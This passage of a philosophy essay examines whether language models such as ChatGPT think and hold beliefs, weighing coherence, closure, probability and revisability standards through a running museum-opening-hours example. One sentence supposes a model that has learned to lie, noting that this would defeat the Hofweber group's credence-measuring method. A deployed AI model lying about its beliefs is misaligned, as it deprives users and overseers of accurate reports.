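2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

On this argument, ChatGPT doesn't think, because if it did, it would be both rational and not rational. The argument applies to belief because beliefs count as thoughts here. A thinker is rational in this sense if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it leads to.

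Stoljar and Zhang mean the claim that thinkers are rational as a description of what thinkers are by and large like, not as a truth by definition, so it allows for the mistakes that psychologists have documented in people. To support it, they ask us to imagine a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, so that none of its beliefs entails or confirms any other belief it arrives at. They think it would be better to conclude that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is an astonishingly irrational one, and Davidson would probably agree. But the system in the example never infers correctly, while their definition requires most inferences to be correct. A system that got two inferences in five right would fail the definition, and the example gives us no reason to deny that it thinks.

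The claim that ChatGPT would not be rational depends on what its evidence is about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that its premises would always be about statistical patterns in text. It would conclude that the museum is closed on Mondays because "closed" often follows "On Mondays the museum is". This would confuse words with the things they stand for, as if someone learned that "Paris" has five letters and concluded that the city has five letters.

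The comparison seems unfair to at least some inferences from text. If twenty guidebooks print the sentence "The museum is closed on Mondays", a reader who has reason to think guidebooks are fairly reliable has good evidence that it is closed then. Stoljar and Zhang would need to show that ChatGPT has nothing that serves as the premise about reliability. They also consider the possibility that its conclusions are about words too, so that its inferences could be correct but only about tokens. In that case, ChatGPT would count as rational by their own definition, and the most they could conclude is that it doesn't think about museums.

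Stoljar and Zhang's premise about ChatGPT could go out of date because it concerns systems available in 2024, whereas their claim about thinkers doesn't depend on any particular model. Higher test scores alone wouldn't refute them, because their objection is to the kind of evidence a model has. They would need a separate argument for a model with a different kind of evidence, such as camera images.

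*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is harder than it looks to support the same premise with a list of ChatGPT's mistakes. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. The failure is then more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. A mistake is evidence that a model lacks a capacity only if that lack explains the mistake better than an obstacle like this does.

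### Thinking without inferring

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise that a thinker must be rational. A system that is irrational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense makes incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, and to infer is to think, so such a system thinks. When a maths teacher finds a bad step in a student's proof, she doesn't conclude that the student made no inference.

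Gottlieb and colleagues check this against several theories of inference, including Cameron Buckner's, on which the simplest inferences are judgments of similarity. Buckner describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes caught in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't easily kick. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine that a storm leaves the sand slightly too thin. A lioness who misjudges the situation, attacks and gets kicked in the head has still made an inference, though a bad one.

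This is a reply to someone who concludes that a system doesn't think because it reasons badly. But a system can also fail to be rational because it makes no inferences at all, as a toaster does. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that language models may make none, but argue that they could still think. A person who moves from "Paris" to "France" because the two are linked in her mind is thinking, although she has not inferred anything. A mind that contained only transitions of this kind is possible in principle, and it would be arational but still a mind. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think at all, they think by association in this way.

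They test whether a transition is associative by asking what would change it. An inference should respond to reasons. An association responds to extinction, in which one thing repeatedly occurs without the other, and to counterconditioning, in which the old response changes from positive to negative or the reverse. For example, someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick whenever she smells it. Telling her that the fish was poisoned, and that lutefisk itself is harmless, won't remove the nausea.

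Gottlieb and colleagues then consider how people change a language model's behaviour. Suppose developers have trained a model only on the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always continues "sleep" with "furiously". If the developers then train it on Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", the link weakens. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as extinction. They classify it as counterconditioning when a model stops producing replies such as "That's a stupid question" because human raters give them low scores. They set aside raising the temperature, which also changes the replies, because it doesn't act on any particular transition.

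Conversation is the hardest case for Gottlieb and colleagues. A user can tell a model that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and the model will say that 4 goes with 9. They grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but reply that a remark can be a system's reason for changing its mind only if the system believes it. In their view, a model's beliefs, if it has any, would be in its weights, which a conversation doesn't change. The model therefore can't come to believe what the user tells it, or have it as a reason for anything.

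This reply depends on a disputed view about which thing is the believer. If a believer can belong to a single conversation, as Chalmers suggests, its beliefs needn't all be in the weights. The reply also seems to rule out too much. A woman who could no longer form lasting memories could still hear that it is Monday, combine this with the museum's opening hours and decide to stay at home. We would say she had made an inference, even if nothing in her long-term memory had changed. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude more cautiously that chatting with a model at best leaves us no better able to tell whether it infers.

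Even if they are right about association, their view offers little support for crediting models with beliefs. On Stich's account, a belief can combine with many other beliefs to produce new ones. A state that merely brought other states to mind would not do this. So a purely associative mind might think without believing anything in his sense.

### Why truth might require coherence

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, and they don't make coherence a condition of this kind. They think pretraining alone doesn't supply this standard, but that it might come from feedback that rewards truthfulness, a camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or a training text that developers chose for being true. A text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the model's states are supposed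 to do.

On this view, coherence is a norm for systems that aim at truth, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. That reason for avoiding contradictions doesn't apply to a base model. Unlike the world people learn from, the text a base model learns from contains many contradictions, and a model that reproduced some of them might be performing its task well.

The text can be inconsistent even if none of its authors contradicts himself. The philosophers of DebateLab@KIT, a research group in Karlsruhe, note that individually consistent views can be inconsistent when combined. For example, three guidebook writers could each have consistent views on whether the museum closes every Monday, whether a certain holiday falls on a Monday, and whether the museum closes on that holiday, but their combined views could be inconsistent.

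| | Closes every Monday | Holiday is a Monday | Closes on the holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | yes | yes | yes |
| Second writer | yes | no | no |
| Third writer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A model that adopted the majority view on each question would be inconsistent, even though each writer is consistent. DebateLab@KIT report computational experiments in which models formed their initial judgments in this way. The resulting conflicts could explain the models' inconsistency.

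A chatbot's inconsistent answers are difficult to judge because its developers may have first trained it on inconsistent text and then trained it for truthfulness, which makes it subject to a norm of consistency. When it contradicts itself, it may be violating a norm on its beliefs, or it may be accurately modeling the inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing these possibilities by training a model from scratch on text whose inconsistency researchers control.

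They also don't think that every norm of rationality applies to current models. Editing a model's weights to correct a mistake changes what it believes, but the model has not responded to evidence. They think we need to know what counts as evidence for a model before we can ask whether it revises its beliefs well. The norms of consistency and probability still apply to whatever beliefs it has after the edit.

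### Reading a credence from a "yes"

The probability rules can apply to a model's beliefs only if those beliefs come in degrees, and a language model assigns its probabilities to tokens. To get from tokens to propositions, Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection. We ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and look at the probabilities it gives to possible replies. Let as(*p*) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "Yes", "Yeah" and "Indeed", and let ds(*p*) be the total for replies that dissent. The model's credence in *p* is then

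cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

Suppose a model is asked "Is it the case that the museum is closed on Mondays?" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Indeed" 0.06 and "Yeah" 0.04, which total 0.60. Dissenting replies total 0.15, including 0.14 for "No". The remaining 0.25 goes to replies such as "I can't look up opening hours". The credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. Using the probability of "Yes" alone would give 0.50, because it would count the other ways of agreeing and the refusals to answer as doubt. Hofweber and colleagues also allow a shortcut using only "Yes" and "No", which here gives 0.50 / 0.64, or about 0.78.

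Now suppose we ask whether the museum is *not* closed on Mondays, and the assenting replies total 0.20 and the dissenting ones 0.30. The credence in the negation is then 0.40. The two credences add up to 1.20, but the probability rules require them to total 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow credences to be incoherent in this way. If the definition of credence guaranteed coherence, we could not use it to find out whether a model was coherent.

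They think the credences ought to add up to 1 because of a theorem of James Joyce's. The Brier score measures the inaccuracy of a set of credences by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Lower scores are better. If the museum is closed on Mondays, credences of 0.80 and 0.40 score 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. If it isn't, they score 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00. Credences of 0.70 and 0.30, which do add up to 1, score 0.18 and 0.98, so they are more accurate either way. Joyce showed that credences that break the probability rules always have a more accurate rival like this, and that credences that obey the rules do not always have one. This gives anyone who aims at accuracy a reason to obey the rules.

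The museum example also shows some limits of the method. English speakers can answer a negative question with "Yes" or "No" and mean the same thing, so a strange total may reflect the wording more than the model's view. Hofweber and colleagues say that they measure only revealed belief, and that the method would fail for a model that had learned to lie. The method also measures only assent. A model could have a credence of 0.80 that the museum is closed on Mondays and still recommend a Monday visit every time. If believing a claim involves using it in inference, we can use the formula to measure how strongly a model believes the claim only once we have some other reason to think the model believes it.

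### Being able to change one's mind

The philosopher Grace Helton defends the revisability view, on which a mental state is a belief only if the believer can rationally revise it in response to any sufficiently strong evidence against it that is available to her. She must be able to do this with her actual psychological mechanisms, and Helton explicitly extends the view to machines. The view doesn't require a believer to be coherent at any time, so a person can have contradictory beliefs about the museum as long as strong enough evidence could change them.

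To be rational, a revision has to come about in the right way. Suppose you believe that there are no extraterrestrials and read in a reliable newspaper that the government has caught one. If you change your mind because of the report, you have revised your belief rationally. But if you fall off your chair in shock and the bump on your head erases the belief, the change isn't a rational revision, even though the report caused it.

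Helton argues for the view from two premises. The first is that we ought to revise our beliefs when we have strong evidence against them, at least if no other evidence outweighs it. The second is that nobody can be rationally required to do what her psychology makes impossible. For example, a person who reads English but no Mandarin isn't irrational for missing a contradiction between a Mandarin text and its English translation. Helton concludes that we must be able to revise our beliefs when we have such evidence against them.

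People often cling to beliefs despite the evidence, but Helton thinks they can still have the capacity to revise them when something blocks it, just as a glass packed in padding is still fragile. In one study she describes, people with a view about drugs that enhance mental performance mostly chose to read an argument for their own side, and hardly changed their minds. Others moderated their views when researchers encouraged them to read an argument for the opposite side, so they had been capable of revision all along.

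A harder case is a man who can't bring himself to believe that his friend has stolen from him, despite conclusive evidence. It seems that he ought to give up his belief in her innocence even though he can't. Helton replies that he may be able to give it up, just not at will. He might change his mind if his affection faded or if he spent years considering the evidence. If nothing compatible with his psychology could ever change his view, then on Helton's account it isn't a belief, and she doubts that he is required to change it, although it would be better if he did.

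Helton holds that a state must be revisable in response to evidence to count as a belief, so a state can be widely used in inference and still not be one. She imagines a man whose religious conviction explains why he prays. He sincerely endorses it and uses it as a premise in all sorts of reasoning, but no evidence could change it. Helton denies that this conviction is a belief, though it has most of the features that Stich and the dispositionalists look for. Many people would rather give up her view than say that this man doesn't believe in God. Helton accepts that the result seems wrong at first but argues that it is right. She offers revisability only as a necessary condition, so she can agree that beliefs must also be available for inference.

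Whether a language model meets her condition depends on what the believer is. Suppose a user pastes in a notice saying that the museum now closes on Tuesdays, and the model changes its answer. If the believer belongs to the conversation, this looks like revision in response to evidence. We would want to check that the model wasn't just repeating the last thing it read, perhaps by testing whether an obvious joke about the opening hours changed its answer as easily. If the believer is the weights, nothing has changed yet. Developers could later train the model on the new hours, but Hofweber and colleagues would regard that as something done to the model from outside, which makes it sound like the bump on the head. But Helton allows revision to be involuntary, unconscious and non-inferential, so training might qualify if the weights changed because of what the notice said.

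## Which coherence standards are there, and how much does each demand?

A woman believes that today is Monday and that the museum is closed every Monday. It would be strange if she had no idea whether it was closed today, but not if she had no idea whether it would be closed in 1,001 days, even though her beliefs imply that it will be, because 1,001 days is exactly 143 weeks. Someone who says that believers must be coherent might mean that she needs a view about today, that she needs a view about every future day, or only that she mustn't contradict herself.

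There are at least eight standards to choose from. Here B(p) means that a person believes p, and cr(p) is her credence in p.

| Standard | Formula | In plain words | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to paraphrases | If sentences s and t say the same thing, she accepts s if and only if she accepts t | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | Agreeing that the museum is "closed" on Mondays but not that it is "shut" |
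| No contradictory pair | Not both B(p) and B(not-p) | Never believe a claim and its denial | Believing that it is closed on Mondays and that it isn't |
| Single-premise obvious closure | If p obviously entails q, and B(p), then B(q) | Believe what plainly follows from any one belief | Believing that it is closed on Mondays and Tuesdays, but not that it is closed on Mondays |
| Several-premise obvious closure | If p₁, …, pₙ together obviously entail q, and B(p₁), …, B(pₙ), then B(q) | Put beliefs together and believe what plainly follows | Believing that it is closed on Mondays and that today is Monday, but not that it is closed today |
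| Consistency of the whole set | Every p such that B(p) could be true together | Have no conflict anywhere, however many beliefs it involves | Believing that it closes every Monday, that the holiday is a Monday, and that it opens on the holiday |
| Full closure | As for several premises, but without "obviously" | Believe everything that follows, however remote | Having no view about whether it will be closed in 1,001 days |
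| Probability rules | cr(p) ≥ 0; cr(p) = 1 if p is a logical truth; cr(p or q) = cr(p) + cr(q) if p and q can't both be true | Share out certainty among the possibilities | Credences of 0.80 that it is closed and 0.40 that it isn't |
| Sensible revision | On learning e, new cr(p) = old cr(p and e) / old cr(e) | Change your mind as far as the news warrants | Learning that closing day has moved to Tuesday, and still expecting a locked door on Monday |

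The standards get more demanding only roughly in this order. A person who believed every proposition would satisfy full closure, because she would have nothing left to infer, but she would also believe every contradiction. A person whose only belief was that the museum is closed on Mondays would be consistent but would fail even the mildest form of closure. However, if someone satisfies full closure and has no contradictory pair of beliefs, her beliefs must all be consistent with one another. If they were inconsistent, they would entail some claim and its denial, and under full closure she would believe both.

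### Rewording and contradiction

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of a cup to the right of a dog. Anyone who believes this should also agree that the dog is to the left of the cup, since the two sentences describe the same state of affairs. If belief is an attitude to a proposition, someone who believes what one sentence says already believes what its paraphrases say, so only her answers can break this standard. A model that calls a museum "closed" on Mondays but denies that it is "shut" therefore gives us a reason to doubt that either answer expresses a belief. The standard has to be limited to wordings the believer understands, because a tourist who knows no French can't be expected to agree that "le musée est fermé le lundi".

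Contradictory statements don't always come from contradictory beliefs. *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston, 2022) gives the example of someone who says that lichen is a type of moss and later denies it. She may have learned something in the meantime, or she may have been lying to get a friend who fears fungus to come hiking. But people do sometimes seem to believe both sides of a contradiction. The philosopher Tamar Gendler once borrowed money from a friend because she had forgotten her wallet, then looked for her wallet to put the money in. We wouldn't conclude from this that she had no beliefs about her wallet.

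Believing a claim and also believing its denial is different from believing the two joined by "and". Johnston describes a case of Davidson's in which a learner driver, Carlos, believes on good evidence that he will fail his test. Because this thought is painful, he also comes to believe that he won't fail. It is much harder to imagine him believing that he will both fail and not fail. To believe that, he would have to combine his two beliefs, as several-premise closure would require.

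### Conclusions nobody needs

Single-premise closure demands more than it seems to in simple cases. If someone told us that the museum was closed on Mondays and Tuesdays, but wasn't sure whether it was closed on Mondays, we would wonder whether she had understood her own words. But "The museum is closed on Mondays" also obviously entails "Either the museum is closed on Mondays or it is raining in Lima", and any other claim could replace the one about Lima. These consequences are endless, and hardly anyone has ever thought of one.

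Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, objects that the mind is finite and that it would be irrational to fill one's memory with as many consequences of one's beliefs as possible. This objection applies only to explicit beliefs, which a person has formed and stored, because implicit beliefs don't take up room. So it doesn't rule out closure if closure requires only implicit belief in the consequences. On that reading, the woman only has to be ready to agree if someone brings up Martian elephants, and she needn't have thought about them beforehand.

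Jane Friedman proposes a stronger rule against clutter, that a person must not believe a claim if having a view on the matter would serve none of her interests. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) reply with an example in *In Defense of Clutter*. You believe that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You don't care what your neighbour takes to work, but the question crosses your mind. It is hard to see what would be wrong with answering it. They suggest that any rule against clutter would govern which questions we ask and consider, not which answers we believe. This seems right, and it means that avoiding clutter doesn't excuse someone who fails to see an obvious answer to a question she is already considering.

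Harman's other objection is that people often shouldn't believe what their beliefs entail. Suppose the woman arrives on Monday and sees visitors going in with tickets. Her beliefs entail that the museum is closed, but she should give up one of them instead of concluding that the visitors are an illusion. Harman (2012) therefore proposes only a modest link between logic and reasoning in *Change in View*: if your beliefs immediately imply something, that can be a reason to believe it.

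Field (2009), in *What Is the Normative Role of Logic?*, answers that a person ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion, but can comply either by adding a belief or by dropping one. The formulas for closure work the same way, since they describe what a person believes at a given time, not how she came to believe it. So a model doesn't violate closure if it says the museum is closed on Mondays, then withdraws this when it conflicts with a notice the user pasted in.

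### A thousand obvious steps

If the woman believes that today is Monday, and she believes whatever her beliefs obviously entail, then she believes that tomorrow is Tuesday. That belief obviously entails that the next day is Wednesday, so she believes that too, and so on. After 1,001 steps, we have to say she believes it will be Monday in 1,001 days, even if she has never thought about it and would need a pencil to work it out.

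The vagueness of "obvious" is only part of the trouble. What day it will be in 1,001 days is not at all obvious, but closure still implies that she believes the conclusion, because closure applies again to every belief it produces.

Mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, and some of their steps have several premises. Someone who believed the axioms of a theory, and whose beliefs were closed under obvious steps, would therefore believe all its theorems. Kurt Gödel proved that every entailment in standard first-order logic has a proof made up of simple steps. So if each of those steps is obvious, several-premise obvious closure demands as much as full closure.

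Nobody meets that demand. Field gives the example of the belief that no continuous function maps a line segment onto a whole square (roughly, that no unbroken line could pass through every point of the square). He thinks any rational person would have believed this until Giuseppe Peano constructed such a function. The old belief was inconsistent with certain background beliefs about sets, and each step needed to expose the inconsistency was presumably small. It would be absurd to call mathematicians before Peano irrational for believing it, and even more absurd to deny that they believed it.

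### Stopping the chain

One way to stop the chain is to limit the number of steps. Field considers listing simple rules and requiring only what follows from a single application of one of them. Someone who believes that today is Monday is then obliged to take the first step. She has only a potential obligation to take the second, which becomes actual once she has taken the first.

This works for a norm, because she can fail to do what she ought to do, and then the next obligation never comes into force. It doesn't work for a condition on belief if a believer believes whatever follows in one step, because she then takes the first step by definition and the chain starts again. To stop the chain, we need Harman's distinction between explicit and implicit belief. Someone who explicitly believes the premises must at least implicitly believe what follows in one step, but her implicit beliefs don't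 produce further requirements until she makes them explicit. The woman is ready to say that tomorrow is Tuesday, and once she has said it, she will be ready to say what follows from it.

Field also proposes that the requirement applies only when the premises and the conclusion are in question. If nobody has asked about 1,001 days from now, she needn't have a view about it. If somebody does ask, the days in between are still not in question, so she can say that she would have to work it out. A questioner could lead her to the right answer by taking her through the days one at a time, but by then she would have carried out the proof, which is a normal way to acquire a belief.

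On a less helpful view, a believer is only committed to the consequences of her beliefs and need not believe them. The woman who believes that today is Monday is committed to its being Monday in 1,001 days, whether or not she realises it, and would be mistaken to deny it. She can be committed to every theorem without having an infinite mind. This view also answers John MacFarlane's complaint, quoted by Field, that if logic bound us only where we noticed an entailment, then the less logic we knew, the freer we would be to believe whatever we pleased. But that complaint is about how we ought to revise our beliefs. A person's commitments can't help us establish that she believes a claim, because we have to establish that she believes it before we can say she is committed to what follows from it.

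Field thinks there is no general answer to what counts as obvious, because it depends both on the person being assessed and on who is assessing them. He accepts this because he thinks norms are relative in the same way. This relativity is harder to accept in a condition on belief, because whether a language model believed that the museum was closed on Mondays would then depend partly on who was assessing it. An interpretationist could perhaps accept that, but someone who takes beliefs to be stored sentences could not.

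### A guidebook with a mistake in it

In 1964 David Makinson, then a graduate student, was reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics. Its author acknowledged in the preface that the book must still contain errors, though he presumably believed each thing he had written in it. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) looks back on the short article he published about this in 1965, in which he concluded that such an author "is being rational even though inconsistent".

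Probability theory supports Makinson's view. Suppose the writer of a guidebook makes 100 claims, including the one about the museum, and has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent of one another, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. She should therefore think that at least one claim is probably false. She can reasonably believe each claim while doubting that they are all true, but this violates several-premise closure, since the 100 claims obviously entail their conjunction.

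If believing something takes a credence of at least 0.9, closure fails when she adds her eleventh claim. Each added claim makes the conjunction slightly less likely. The conjunction of her first ten claims has a probability of about 0.904, so she can believe it, but adding the eleventh lowers the probability to about 0.895, so she can't believe that conjunction.

With 100 claims, the probability that the book contains a mistake is 63 per cent. That is arguably too low for her to believe outright that it contains one, so her beliefs aren't inconsistent. With 500 claims, the probability that they are all true falls below 1 per cent, and she should be more confident that the book contains a mistake than she is of any single claim in it. So if she believes the claims, it seems she should also believe that the book contains a mistake, and then her beliefs can't all be true.

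Makinson considers how a writer who admits that her book contains mistakes could become consistent. She could stop admitting it, but that would be overconfident. She could delete claims until she was sure no mistakes were left, but the book would end up very short. She could also keep checking every claim, and she should for a while, but eventually the checking will take more time than it is worth. Harman makes the same point about everyone. A rational person who knows she is fallible ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, and once she does, her beliefs can't all be true.

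Henry Kyburg had already raised a similar problem about a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing, which seems high enough for us to believe that it will lose. If we combine these beliefs, we conclude that no ticket will win, which we know is false. Kyburg rejected the step of combining them, and called the habit of insisting on it "conjunctivitis". He didn't think we should avoid the problem by refusing to believe that a given ticket will lose, because requiring certainty would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

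### How quickly uncertainty adds up

None of this shows that we should stop putting beliefs together. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains what remains of closure when we aren't certain of the premises. She defines the uncertainty of a claim as one minus its probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.05. If A₁, …, Aₙ together entail C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

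The uncertainty of the conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Edgington credits Ernest Adams with recognising the importance of this fact, and Makinson traces it to George Boole in 1854.

Edgington explains why this is true by imagining a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise. End to end they would measure 1.7, so to fit in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap for the probability that both are true. Since the conclusion is true whenever both premises are, its probability is at least 0.7. Its uncertainty is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2.

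Now suppose the woman has a credence of 0.95 that the museum is closed on Mondays and the same credence that today is Monday. The uncertainties add up to 0.10, so her credence that the museum is closed today should be at least 0.90. It could reasonably be higher, because the museum might be closed today for some other reason. If her credence is 0.60, she has made a mistake, whatever else she believes. The same test works on a language model if we can measure its credences.

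The bound applies only when the premises entail the conclusion. If you are 90 per cent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80 per cent sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must be at least 70 per cent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But Edgington points out that if you are 90 per cent sure that Mary will beat John at tennis, and 80 per cent sure that John will beat Sue, you can have any level of confidence that Mary will beat Sue. Mary could easily lose to someone who had lost to John.

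With many premises, the bound does little to limit the conclusion's uncertainty. Twenty premises at 0.95 have a total uncertainty of 1, so the conclusion could have a probability of 0. Kyburg's lottery is an extreme case. Each of a million tickets has a 0.000001 chance of winning, so the uncertainties add up to 1, and the conclusion that no ticket wins is certainly false. Makinson compares joining beliefs together to compressing a digital image, where each compression may lose something, but the loss is tolerable if the image starts out sharp and isn't compressed too often.

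The same arithmetic explains why a contradiction among a few claims is worse than one among many. If some claims can't all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 1. Two contradictory claims therefore can't both have a credence above 0.5, and three jointly inconsistent claims can't all have a credence above two-thirds. But 100 jointly inconsistent claims can each have a credence of 0.99.

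Makinson suggests tolerating a known inconsistency when the smallest set of conflicting beliefs is large and the conflict would be hard to resolve. A chatbot that says the museum is closed every Monday and also open seven days a week meets neither condition, because only two claims conflict and the chatbot could simply withdraw one.

### Logical omniscience

Some of the best-known formal models of belief assume full closure, meaning that a person believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

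Jaakko Hintikka's model, from his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), represents what a person believes by a set of possible worlds, which are the complete ways things could be that fit with everything she believes. She believes a proposition if and only if it is true in all of them. Suppose she believes that the museum is closed every Monday and that today is Monday. Both are true in every world in her set, so the museum is closed today in all of those worlds, and she believes that too. She also believes everything else her beliefs entail, no matter how long the proof, and every logical truth, because logical truths are true in all possible worlds.

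So the model can't represent the woman who read the notice on Friday and walked to the museum on Monday without making the connection, because in the model anyone who holds both beliefs also believes the conclusion. Hintikka took his results to show what a person couldn't defensibly deny once someone had pointed out the consequences of her beliefs. On that reading, the model describes what her beliefs commit her to, but not which conclusions she has actually drawn.

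Robert Stalnaker treats a proposition as just the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "7 × 143 = 1,001" and "2 + 2 = 4" therefore express the same proposition, because both are true in every world, and anyone who believes one believes the other. Any two mathematical truths then count as paraphrases of each other, so the requirement to give the same answer to paraphrases becomes extremely demanding. Stalnaker responds that someone who seems not to know a mathematical truth actually doesn't know which proposition the sentence expresses. That may be plausible for a difficult theorem, but the woman walking to the museum understood the notice. Stalnaker also allows that a person's beliefs can be divided into separate parts that she hasn't brought together, which philosophers call fragmentation.

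The probability rules lead to a similar problem, because they require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. Alonzo Church proved that no computer program can identify all and only the logical truths. Field explains that a program that assigned them all a credence of 1 would therefore have to assign 1 to some other claims too. If its language included arithmetic, some of those claims would contradict even a very weak theory of arithmetic, so the program would have to assign that theory a credence of 0. A language model runs on a computer, so it can't obey the probability rules throughout such a language without this absurd result.

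In other ways the probability rules demand less than full closure does. Suppose again that believing something requires a credence of at least 0.9, and that a person's credences obey the rules. She never believes both a claim and its denial, because her credences in the two add up to 1. She believes everything that follows from any one of her beliefs, because a conclusion is never less probable than a premise that entails it. But she needn't believe what follows from several of her beliefs together, and like the guidebook writer she can have beliefs that can't all be true.

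Credences can also represent a mixture of opinions. A model that adopted every majority opinion of the three guidebook writers who disagreed about the holiday would contradict itself. If it instead gave each of those opinions a credence of two-thirds, it would obey the probability rules, because an average of consistent opinions always does.

### Changing one's mind sensibly

A person could wake up each day with a completely new set of opinions and still satisfy all the other standards. To rule this out, we need a standard that compares her beliefs at different times.

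The usual rule for updating credences is conditionalisation. Suppose the woman is 90 per cent sure that the museum is closed today, and then sees someone leaving with a fresh bag from the museum shop. She thinks the chance of seeing this was 5 per cent if the museum was closed and 80 per cent if it was open. Before she saw the bag, her credence that the museum was closed and she would see such a bag was 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.045. Her credence that she would see one at all was 0.045 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.125. Her new credence that the museum is closed should be 0.045 / 0.125, or 0.36.

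Harman doubts that finite creatures could update their credences by conditionalisation in general. To be ready for any new evidence, a person would need credences for combinations of claims as well as single claims, and 30 yes-or-no claims have more than a billion combinations. Conditionalisation also can't describe someone who learns a theorem by proving it, because the probability rules already required them to be certain of it.

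Harman prefers a looser account. He thinks people should be conservative, changing their view only when they have a positive reason and then as little as they can. They should also try to make their view more coherent, which mainly means that it explains more and leaves less unexplained. These aims can conflict when someone discovers that her beliefs are inconsistent but could restore consistency only by giving up a great deal else. Harman thinks it can then be rational to put up with the contradiction and try to isolate it, which he recommends to most people who come across a philosophical paradox.

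### Which of them could be conditions on belief?

Any condition for having beliefs must allow that ordinary people have them. Full closure fails this test, as do the probability rules if they must be met exactly. Consistency across all of a person's beliefs fails too, because a guidebook writer would then have no beliefs once she admitted that her book contained a mistake. All three might still be ideals by which we judge beliefs, though Makinson and Harman would deny that consistency is always worth what it takes to achieve.

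The milder standards are more promising as long as we treat them as tendencies. Gendler's wallet example shows that someone can briefly believe both sides of a contradiction. But if a person were as ready to deny that the museum was closed on Mondays as to assert it, and nothing explained the difference, there would be little reason to say that she believed either. The same goes for someone whose answer depended on whether we said "closed" or "shut". Herrmann and Levinstein also treat coherence as a matter of degree, and think that the more coherent a state is, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like. Christopher Cherniak similarly proposes that a believer needs only minimal rationality.

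This approach also requires some belief revision, though not conditionalisation. If someone accepted that the museum had moved its closing day from Monday to Tuesday, but kept planning her Mondays as if it were closed, we would doubt that she had understood the news or believed it.

Obvious closure is defensible if we apply it to a few premises at a time, allow for uncertainty, and require the conclusion only when the matter is in question. But it isn't always clear when a matter is in question. Suppose a user asks whether to visit a museum today, and the model recommends the visit but corrects itself when the user mentions Mondays. If a question arises only when someone puts it into words, the model hasn't violated closure, because the user never asked which days the museum closes. If a question arises whenever a sensible answer depends on it, the model should have considered the opening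 hours without being prompted. This broader reading fits better with the idea that believers rely on what they believe, since they usually have to do so without a reminder.

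## What do the criteria proposed for language models require?

The main proposals for deciding whether a language model believes something require some coherence but allow for lapses, and none requires the model to believe every consequence of its beliefs. They differ in what they examine. Some philosophers would judge a model by what it writes. Others would look inside it for a state that separates true claims from false ones, or would require both suitable internal states and suitable behaviour.

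### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel introduced belief* to let us discuss what a machine takes to be true without first deciding whether it is conscious. He suggests five conditions for belief* in a system that only produces text.

| Condition | What the model must do | In the museum case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Consistently state the claim, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about it | It says that the museum is closed on Mondays whenever a user asks |
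| Inference: relying on the claim | Frequently state the claim when it is relevant to something else the model is writing, such as the answer to a different question | It mentions the closing day when a user asks which day to visit |
| Negation | Rarely deny the claim or profess ignorance of it, and rarely deny what plainly follows from it and the model's other beliefs* | It hardly ever says that the museum is open on Mondays, or that it has no idea |
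| Inference: combining claims | When the claim and other beliefs* plainly imply a conclusion that matters to the truth of what the model is about to write, commonly state the conclusion or get into a state that makes stating it later easier | Believing* that today is Monday, it writes that the museum is closed today |
| Stability | Keep these dispositions fairly steady unless evidence against the claim appears | It doesn't switch to Tuesday because a user sounds doubtful |

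The condition about combining claims is a form of several-premise obvious closure, but it applies only when the conclusion is relevant to what the model is about to write. A model that believes* that today is Monday therefore needs no view about what day it will be in 1,001 days until someone asks. Even then, the condition requires only that the model state the conclusion or prepare to state it. To believe* the conclusion, the model would have to meet all five conditions again for that conclusion. The condition therefore doesn't start the chain of obvious steps that could otherwise lead us to credit every believer with believing every theorem.

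The wording fits advice less well, because "Go today and try the café" is neither true nor false, so its truth can't depend on whether the museum is closed. The condition about relying on the claim does cover advice, since it applies to anything the model writes to which the claim is relevant. A model that kept recommending Monday visits without mentioning the closing day would fail this condition, even if it answered every direct question about opening hours correctly.

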